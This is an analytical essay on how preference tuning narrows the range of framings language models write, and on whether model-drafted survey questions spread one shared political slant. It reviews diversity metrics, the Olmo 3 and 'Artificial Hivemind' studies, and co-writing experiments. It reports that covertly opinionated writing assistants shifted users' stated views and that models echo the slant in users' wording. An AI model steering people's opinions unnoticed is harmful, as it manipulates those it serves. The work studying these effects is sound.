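Stance-distribution matching changes how often each side appears, but in the theory it doesn't change how the model chooses among texts on the same side. If tuning has reduced the privacy framings to a single stock sentence about telling secrets to a machine, that sentence will appear more often. The method therefore helps more with slant than with lost diversity.

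In the two trial runs, one language model rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the training rewarded one value while holding another to a target mix. The rewarded value came to dominate as intended, and in one run it rose from 43% to 97% of default answers. For the other value, the distance from the target mix (0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in that run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The second run improved mainly because it produced fewer neutral answers. These are modest results from two small experiments, and the same model judged the answers during training and in the final test.

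The practical version also applies its target to all the questions on a value combined. A model could therefore meet an even target by writing only safety framings for questions about crime reporting and only privacy framings for questions about phone searches. A designer who wants both sides of each question would need the stricter version, which requires many more samples per question.

The developer has to write the target down as numbers, which makes the choice visible, but it is still a political choice. For instance, the targets in both runs gave no weight to balanced answers. Someone would also have to decide whether a view held by 5% of the public should supply 5% of the framings or half of them.

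### Copying the variety of people

Skobelev and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to fine-tune the model on enough examples from the people whose variety it should match. They measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

$$C(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

If people choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, the probability that two of their choices match is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. For drafts from the model tuned at β = 0.1, it is about 0.97, or 1.9 times as high. The researchers prove that the gap between these two probabilities can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the model's. The model's variety must therefore approach the human level as its distribution approaches the human one. The bound is loose when the two distributions are far apart. In this example, it allows a gap of 0.98, while the actual gap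 is 0.45.

The researchers tested the idea on three large opinion surveys, asking four models to answer as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the models' answers repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents' answers did. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. In the same exercise with computer programs, two of the models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level.

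This is the strongest evidence that narrowness is not permanent, but choosing among listed answers is much easier than writing questions. The measure also doesn't show which answer is favored. A model that writes A 40% of the time and B 60% scores 0.52, the same as people who choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. Training on the people's own answers should also make the model's shares match theirs, but a designer who checks only the variety could miss a slant.

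The people who collect the examples decide what the model is trained to match. Training a model to write framings this way would take thousands of questions written by people, and few organisations have such a collection for contested issues. The model would also learn any bias those writers share, such as a preference for writing questions as statements to agree with. A designer who wants more variety than human question writers usually provide would have no examples to train the model on.

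### Rewarding difference itself

Other methods need no example of the right mix. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) puts a role number in the model's prompt, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for answers that differ in meaning from those of the other roles. The paper reports that 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. The model's scores on general ability tests also rose, and it still gives its usual single answer when the prompt has no number. The method would suit a designer who wants many drafts from a model that other people use for ordinary work.

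The reward for being different goes only to answers that a reward model judges to be above a quality threshold. If the reward model has learned its raters' dislike of a view, framings that express that view may get no reward. Distance in meaning is also a poor measure of political balance, since drafts about very different crimes can all support framing A.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide an answer's reward by how often the model gives it. If 20 drafts each have a reward of 1, and 16 use framing A while 4 use B, each A draft's reward becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each B draft's becomes 1/0.2 = 5. In theory, the model settles where each framing's share is proportional to its original reward, so equally good framings appear equally often. In their grid experiment, this training recovered all the equally good solutions, while standard training settled on one. The method requires someone to decide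 which drafts count as the same framing. If every new crime counts as a new framing, the model can satisfy the rule by varying the crime, without mentioning privacy.

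## How much diversity is lost, and how sound are the measurements?

The algebra of preference tuning predicts that a tuned model will write fewer kinds of framing than its base model did. Outsiders can't calculate how many fewer for a particular chatbot, because they don't know the reward gaps. Researchers instead have to generate texts and measure how much they differ, and the result depends heavily on what they count as a difference.

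### Four measures

Suppose a model writes sixteen wordings of the crime-reporting question. The simplest measure counts distinct words and phrases. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so a fair count has to allow for length. If the wordings contain $T$ word sequences of length $n$, of which $U$ are distinct, and the model's vocabulary has $V$ entries, the adjusted count is

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

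The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. The lexical diversity score is the average of the ratio over sequences of one to five words.

For semantic diversity, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. With $K$ texts and vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

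$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A third measure is based on contradictions between texts. A classifier estimates how likely one text is to imply another and how likely it is to contradict it. The score is 0 if all the texts imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. The measure suits essays better than survey questions, because questions can contradict each other only through their premises.

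The Vendi Score estimates the effective number of different texts. Researchers put the cosines for all pairs into a $K \times K$ matrix, divide it by $K$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen copies of one text score 1, sixteen unrelated texts score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated texts score 2. Fifteen copies of one text plus one unrelated text score only 1.26. That is a little low for a designer's purposes, because a framing has to appear only once to be usable, and the designer can discard the fourteen extra copies.

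### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied all four measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released copies of the models from each stage of post-training, so the researchers could see at which stage diversity disappeared. They compared 13 copies on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, stories and contested topics, and generated 16 outputs per prompt.

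The thirteen copies are the base model and twelve versions trained from it along three lines. In the Think line, the model first learned to reason before answering by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. It then went through DPO and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct line used the same three stages, but its example answers came from more sources and left out the reasoning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

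| Training line | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line started its imitation stage from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. Its broader examples restored much of that diversity, but DPO then removed almost exactly the amount restored. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when diversity disappears more than it affects how much is left at the end. However, the two lines differ in more than the number of data sources, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of using more sources.

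The researchers also switched off the Think models' reasoning and report that this restored no diversity. In their figures, however, the diversity of the final model's summaries roughly doubled, although the summaries also became much worse. On contested topics, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, so a designer would gain almost nothing by telling such a model to answer without thinking first.

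### The loss on contested topics

Karouzos and colleagues used a set of prompts called PRISM to test whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics.

| Measure on PRISM | Base model | Instruct | Think | RL-Zero (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Contradiction | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.06–1.09 |
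| Effective number of outputs, out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2–4.6 |

Both finished models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. The effective number of outputs fell correspondingly, but it is calculated from the same embeddings, so it isn't independent evidence. The contradiction score changed much less. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, and Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence.

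On PRISM, the Think line lost 75% of the base model's diversity when it was trained to imitate examples, and only another 3% during preference tuning with DPO. The Instruct line's broader examples restored only about an eighth of what Think had lost, though they helped much more on other tasks. Preference tuning can narrow a model, but in this family most of the loss on contested topics happened before that stage.

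Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss on value questions as the steepest in the Think line, but a news-summary task lost slightly more (80%). WildBench, the other set they chose to test for a range of values, lost 48%, less than most tasks. Training clearly reduces diversity on contested topics, but there is little sign that it does so more than on other subjects. The measures also don't show which views were lost. The researchers point out that outputs could become very similar overall and still preserve the stances that matter, or stay varied and drop a stance completely.

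### Different words, same question

On PRISM, lexical diversity tripled after tuning, while semantic diversity fell by more than three quarters. Stories showed the same pattern, with lexical diversity rising from 0.23 to 0.80 and semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lexical gain is probably due to repetition in the base model's output, because base models tend to repeat phrases when sampled with little randomness, as this one was. With its recommended settings, the base model's lexical score on PRISM rises to 0.38, still only about half of the tuned models' scores. Wording can therefore remain varied even when responses become much less varied in meaning.

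A designer could easily miss this. Suppose a tuned model returns these three wordings:

> A man tells his chatbot that he is going to burn down a neighbour's house. Should it alert the police?

> Imagine that software learns of a poisoning days before it happens. Ought the company behind it to warn someone?

> Lives might be saved if digital helpers passed on threats of violence. Would you want them to?

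Each wording shows the respondent a victim and offers nothing to weigh against the victim's safety, even though the wordings have no noun in common and vary in length, tone and crime. Asking twenty wordings like these would amount to asking framing A twenty times. If 75% said yes to each, the designer might conclude that the public's view did not depend on wording, without having tested the wording that could change it.

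The reverse can happen too:

> People tell AI assistants about crimes they are planning. Should an assistant report them?

> People tell AI assistants about crimes they are imagining. Should an assistant report them?

Thirteen of the fourteen words are the same, but the second question introduces the novelist and the false alarm. A word count would treat the two questions as near-duplicates. An embedding model probably would too, because the topic, the form and nearly all the words match. Embeddings should catch many sets that say the same thing in different words, but they may also discard a variant that changes the question.

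### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

Some of the base model's variety came from wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity again using only correct outputs. About 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, and 57–64% on maths. Only 38% and less than 10% remained on two sets of programming problems, so the diversity lost there had mostly been wrong answers.

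Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide the loss on PRISM in this way. A base model may go off topic or continue the prompt instead of answering it, and both raise diversity as measured by embedding distance. When a GPT model compared answers to the PRISM prompts, it preferred the finished Instruct model's answers to the base model's 91% of the time, and the finished Think model's 94% of the time. Some of the 78% of diversity that was lost probably came from text that no designer would want.

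RL-Zero is the best evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model. The six RL-Zero models kept at least 90% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, even though they were trained without a KL penalty, and removing that penalty should in theory allow the most extreme narrowing. This is probably because most of them were rewarded for maths, code or following instructions, which favour neither side of a contested issue. That makes RL-Zero a very different test from RLHF. The models also kept many of the base model's faults, since the judge preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's only 52–63% of the time. A designer who used such a model would get a wider range of drafts but have to discard more of them.

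### The Artificial Hivemind

Olmo 3 is only one family of fairly small models. The best-known evidence that the problem is general comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They report 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a single model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so combining models may add less variety than designers hope. For example, two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

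The paper's most prominent example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models formed two main groups, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the reward models that developers use in preference tuning. They collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since any correlation shrinks when the items compared hardly differ. But if a reward model scores two equally good framings differently, preference tuning can amplify the difference. The result would therefore matter even if the similarity figures were misleading.

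### What should a similarity of 0.8 be compared with?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a null comparison, which shows what the score would be if the suspected effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen with twice as much oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that, whether or not they share an idea. In the current version of the Hivemind paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is not a matched baseline.

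The suspected effect is that models repeat the same ideas, so a better baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this on answers from 43 of the original models. For 50 requests they grouped the answers by clustering the embeddings, and for 15 they had Claude Fable 5 read a sample of the answers and label the idea in each. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels, compared with 0.11 for answers to different requests. By the original standard, which counts similarity above 0.8 as convergence, 32% of the pairs with different ideas would qualify with clustering and 20% with labels.

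An effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of a single model's pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The comparison is still imperfect because the different-idea pairs mix answers from many models, while a single model's answers may share a style regardless of content. Correcting for this could shrink the effect further.

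The re-evaluation also shows that embeddings track ideas only roughly. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that shares an idea has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Framings A and B ask the same thing about the same technology, so they could easily score as similar although they pull respondents in opposite directions. A designer who deleted every wording above some similarity threshold might delete the privacy framing.

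### One big idea and a long tail

Counting the ideas in the time metaphors gives a different picture from inspecting a plot. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. In the original researchers' data, 90% of the 2,150 answers used a river and only 3% used weaving, so there was no real second group. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 81% used a river. The rest were spread thinly across thieves, sculptors, trains and many other comparisons. Most of these rarer ideas came from five models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river.

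This undercuts the description in the Hivemind paper but hardly the concern it raises, because one idea with an 85% share is more concentrated than two equal ones. The shape of the distribution does matter for remedies, since a model that sometimes produces rare ideas may produce more of them when asked. The same researchers tried five rewordings of the request, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five spread the answers more widely in embedding space. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers about doubled. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

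They cite this result against the view that only changes to training can restore diversity. An earlier version of the Hivemind paper called for changes to training after one sampling method failed, but the failure of one method is weak evidence about the others. Jiang and colleagues now treat changes to training and changes at the time of use as parts of the same solution.

### Comparing models with people

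Neither side of this dispute had a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does it constantly might accurately reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using an existing collection of replies that volunteers had written to chatbot-style prompts. They had 23 open models answer 390 of these prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each. Using the same embedding model as the Hivemind paper, they found an average similarity of 0.86 between answers from one model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with many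 people by arguing that many users consult the same model. It is fairer to compare different models with different people, and that gap is about half as large. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the languages, but less alike in Basque.

Each prompt had only about three human answers, which were a quarter as long as the models' answers. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in diversity between one model and several people, so length doesn't explain the gap. The researchers did not repeat that check for the comparison between models.

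The human figure of 0.66 is also below the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. The prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with models sharing a style that makes even their different ideas look alike. Models therefore probably write less varied text than people, though by a much smaller margin than the first comparison suggested. The margin for survey questions on contested issues is unknown, since all these prompts were general chat requests.

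Models' output isn't always narrow, either. On programming problems, some of the models that Skobelev and colleagues tested wrote more varied programs than people did, even before the researchers fine-tuned them. The most varied model's programs were 0.74 times as similar to one another as people's were. But Davey and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma models looked unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were producing incoherent strings of characters.

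## Would a model's default framings replace the designer's biases?

Models probably write less varied text than people do, and on American issues much of it leans left. How much this affects a consultation depends on whether the designer's own leanings still shape the framings once a model writes them.

Suppose two designers ask the same model to write a question about whether AI assistants should report crimes. One was once stalked, and the other defends political prisoners. If the model's default framing replaces theirs, both get much the same question. If the model instead repeats the slant it picks up from each request, they get questions with opposite slants. If the model's default mixes with each designer's slant, each gets a question somewhere between the two.

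Replacing a single designer's biases with a model's could be an improvement if the model is closer to neutral. The main worry is that if many designers use the model's framings, their biases, which now differ, could become the same.

### Writers who adopt the model's view

The best-known evidence of replacement comes from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue that social media is either good or bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts.

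Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Some of the influence lasted beyond the post. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

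Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants typed 63% of their sentences without help and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was still about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes on the post as among those who finished in under 160 seconds. Few writers noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

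In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works by interviewing 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions. Suggestions often appeared before participants had finished thinking, and participants switched from working out their own views to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". When participants edited a suggestion, they often changed the words but kept the framing. They felt in control throughout because they could always reject a suggestion or change it later.

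Checking whether a suggested framing is wrong does little to protect a designer from slant, because framings A and B of the crime-reporting question would both pass.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures partly reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because an assistant that continues a post about loneliness will suggest more about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

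Those assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, since 86% of the full sentences they suggested took the assigned side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o without telling them which side to favour. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, bullet points and a paragraph. A model wrote a paragraph from one of these, which the participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own. About 10,000 readers then rated both versions without being told that AI might be involved.

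The AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. No two models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure. The political measure was extremity, and the proposals leaned left and right in equal numbers, so this shift isn't the replacement of one political opinion by another. The models mainly made the writers' manner more assertive and more cheerful. That could still matter in a survey, because an assertive opening may influence respondents more. In a further experiment, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did.

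The ratings changed less when the writer supplied more material. Across the 20 ratings on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's number to work from and 4.8 points when it had a full paragraph to rewrite. A designer who types "write ten questions about AI and crime" gives the model even less than a number, so the model's default framings are most likely to replace the designer's biases in that case.

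### When the model returns the designer's slant

Other results suggest that a model may echo the designer's biases. When Jakesch and colleagues first tested their writing assistant, its suggestions switched to the writer's side if the writer argued strongly against the assistant's assigned view. To stop this, they had to insert a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much political signals in a question change a model's answer. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three closed ones. In one part of the study, they asked each question in two versions that differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" in one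 and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The table shows how often a model took opposite sides in the two versions.

| Models | Multiple choice | Open text | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Nearly all of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The open-text figure for the open-weight models is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model judged the answers.

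Premises had a larger effect than terms. For example, an immigration question could mention either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth, much as framings A and B mention safety and privacy. The open-weight models' answers differed by an average of 1.22 points on a five-point scale between opposing premises, and by 0.88 points between opposing terms. The multiple-choice results may exaggerate the effect of premises, because the models rated their agreement with a statement, and a model that agreed with every statement would seem to change its politics completely. But the effect was larger in open text, which gave the models no statement to agree with, for eight of the ten models.

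The models in POLI-SHIFT answered questions rather than writing them, so its figures don't measure how slanted a set of drafts would be. But they suggest that the designer's request affects the slant. One designer might ask for wordings of "whether AI assistants should inform on their users", and another for wordings of "whether AI assistants should alert the police to dangerous people". Each phrase probably sounds neutral to the person who chose it. If the model carries the phrase and its associations into every draft, the whole set will lean toward the designer's view.

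The echo was also stronger in one direction. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues labelled one side of each issue "pro", and models also moved towards that side when the user claimed to be liberal. Compared with neutral survey questions, wording that favoured the pro side moved answers by 0.74 points, while wording against it moved them by 0.23. A pure echo should be about equally strong in both directions. The researchers suggest that models may respond differently to signals that match their own stance, although the neutral questions may also have been closer to one side. Törnberg and Schimmel found larger shifts for Republican askers, so the direction of the imbalance may depend on the kind of signal.

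### A rule for mixtures

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how models shift the stance of posts they edit, also proposed a simple rule for such shifts. It scores opinions from 0 to 1 and treats the model's output as a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = m \times \text{input} + (1-m)\times \nu$$

The weight $m$ is the share of the input's position that remains in the output. The neutral point $\nu$ is the one position that the model leaves unchanged. The model replaces the designer's slant completely when $m$ is 0 and reproduces it exactly when $m$ is 1.

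As an illustration with invented numbers, let 0 be a question that strongly favours privacy, 1 a question that strongly favours reporting, and 0.5 an even one. Three designers write requests with slants of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They use the same model, with $m = 0.4$ and $\nu = 0.7$:

| Slant of the request | Calculation | Slant of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.62 |
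| 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.74 |

The spread shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24, which is $m$ times its former size. The mean moves from 0.50 to 0.62, since in general it shifts by $(1-m)(\nu - \text{old mean})$, here 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The designer who favoured privacy ends up with an even question, and the one whose request was even gets a slanted question.

The experiment on social media posts gives a rough estimate of realistic weights. With "good" scored as +1 and "bad" as −1, the control group's sentences averaged about −0.10, and each assistant moved the average by about 0.29. The full sentences the assistants suggested averaged roughly 0.8 in the assigned direction. By the formula for the mean, the favourable assistant had a weight of 0.29/0.9, or 32%, and the critical one had a weight of 0.29/0.7, or 41%. Both weights could be higher, because the suggestions that completed a half-written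 sentence were less one-sided. The participants typed most of the text themselves, so a model that writes the whole question from a short request could easily have a larger weight.

A straight line is only an approximation, and Tsirtsis and colleagues ran their simulations with curves estimated from their data. The rule also fits badly with the finding that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme. If this holds for writers on both sides of an issue, the model moves their positions apart, which requires $m$ greater than 1. The task may explain the difference, because Röttger and colleagues found the effect strongest when the model expanded bullet points, whereas the rule was meant for edited posts. The rule probably suits a designer who asks for a neutral rewording better than one who asks for a persuasive opening.

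The model's share grows with repeated use. If the designer who favoured privacy sends the first result back for another rewrite, the slant rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and then to about 0.67 after a third pass. Something similar could happen when organisations borrow one another's questions and each has a model polish them. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a Twitter network in which people keep adjusting to one another's AI-edited posts. The average opinion moved up to 8.9 times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it, although survey designers probably influence one another much less than the simulated users did.

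### Many different errors or one shared error

The mixing rule also gives a way to test the worry about many designers. Choose a reference point for what counts as fair, and measure every slant as a distance from it. As with the human question writers earlier, designer $k$'s slant is a shared part $b$ plus a personal part $d_k$. Let $g$ be the distance of the model's neutral point from the same reference. The question that the designer gets back has the slant

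$$m\,d_k + \big[\,m\,b + (1-m)\,g\,\big].$$

The model shrinks the personal part, which averaging over many designers would have removed anyway. It also mixes its own bias into the shared part, which averaging can't remove. If the personal parts have variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent, the typical error of the average over $K$ designers is

$$\sqrt{\big[\,m\,b + (1-m)\,g\,\big]^2 + \frac{m^2\sigma^2}{K}}.$$

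The next table continues the illustration, assuming that 0.5 is fair, that designers have no bias in common, and that they vary as much as the three above ($\sigma^2 = 0.06$).

| Designers averaged | Typical error without the model | Typical error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A single designer gets clearly better results with the model, even though it is biased. With four or more designers, using the model makes the overall picture worse, and the error never falls below 0.12 however many designers use it. Each designer may therefore have good reason to use the model even if someone who reads a hundred of their surveys may be worse off as a result.

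This conflict resembles a result about algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone who makes a certain kind of decision relies on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its recruiter's ranking would be less accurate, but the mistakes in it would be independent of the first firm's. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms together no longer do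 better without it.

Designers who choose different chatbots may still share a bias. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether decision systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developer had adapted it. Commercial chatbots learn from overlapping text, which may be why Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from different families.

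Accuracy doesn't require this uniformity. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, for many tasks, numerous equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. A value question likewise has many defensible framings, and a shared default uses only a few of them.

### Is the monoculture worry overstated?

Raghavan has since questioned part of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm leaves more people without a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first firm rejects can still be the best one left when the next firm hires.

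This reply works for jobs but not for framings, because only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of surveys can use the same framing. Suppose that each of twenty designers, working independently, has a 10% chance of thinking of the novelist whose research sets off a false alarm. The chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. If all twenty use the same drafts from one model that has the same 10% chance, the chance that any survey includes the novelist is only 10%. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan grant that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, with no limit on jobs, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. They also accept that a single algorithm wastes the wisdom of crowds if it is only about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces.

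A more serious reply is that human biases are partly shared too, as with polling organisations whose questions drifted in the same direction. In the formula, $b$ is then not zero. If the designers in the illustration all lean 0.2 towards privacy, so that $b = -0.2$, the model's opposite lean nearly cancels theirs and leaves a shared error of 0.04. If they all lean 0.2 towards reporting, the shared error is 0.2 with or without the model. The model increases the shared error only when the blend of its bias and theirs is further from fair than theirs alone. Nobody has measured both biases on the same survey questions, so we don't know which case is more common. The illustration above assumes unbiased designers and a biased model, which is close to the least favourable assumption for the model.

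Designers can also edit a model's output, but the evidence on whether editing removes bias is discouraging. When Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited no more often and liked the model's version just as much. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference to how extreme the opinions seemed. Generating several versions and automatically picking the one closest to the writer's stance cut the effect by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. The researchers think that people might edit more carefully when the stakes are higher, and a professional who has to defend a questionnaire in public probably would. But even a careful editor sees only the considerations the model included, and has to think of the missing ones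 unaided.

The most promising reply is that one known bias is easier to deal with than many unknown ones. Hedden and Raghavan argue this about discrimination in hiring, which is easier to trace when every outcome depends on one algorithm. A single audit of a popular model's default framings could help everyone who uses it, while nobody is likely to audit a hundred designers. In the illustration, designers who knew the model had moved the average by 0.12 could look for wordings that moved it back.

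Such an audit would need an outside reference, like any check for a shared bias, and somebody would have to repeat it for each issue and each new model version. A test with only neutral requests would miss the slant that comes from a designer's own wording, which POLI-SHIFT suggests can be large.

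## Does prompting for diversity widen the set of framings?

A designer who wants framings that a model leaves out can prompt it for a wider range in several ways, without retraining it. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns jokes, chat answers and opinions rather than survey questions.

### Raising the temperature

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time and draws each from a set of probabilities. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, a temperature of $t$ replaces each probability $Q(x)$ with

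$$Q^t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{x'} Q(x')^{1/t}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. Suppose a draft begins "A user is planning to", and the next word is "poison" with a probability of 70%, "rob" with 20% and "stab" with 10%. At a temperature of 1.5, these become 59%, 25% and 16%. The crimes vary more across drafts, but every draft still presents the respondent with a case that has a victim.

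Temperature could help more if the choice of framing depended on a single early word. If the model chose the safety framing 98.3% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a temperature of 1.5 would lower that to 94%. The chance that twenty drafts all leave out privacy would fall from 71% to 27%. But the same setting makes every other word choice more random too. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that even temperatures of 1.1 to 1.3 raised word variety far above the human level and led to nonsense.

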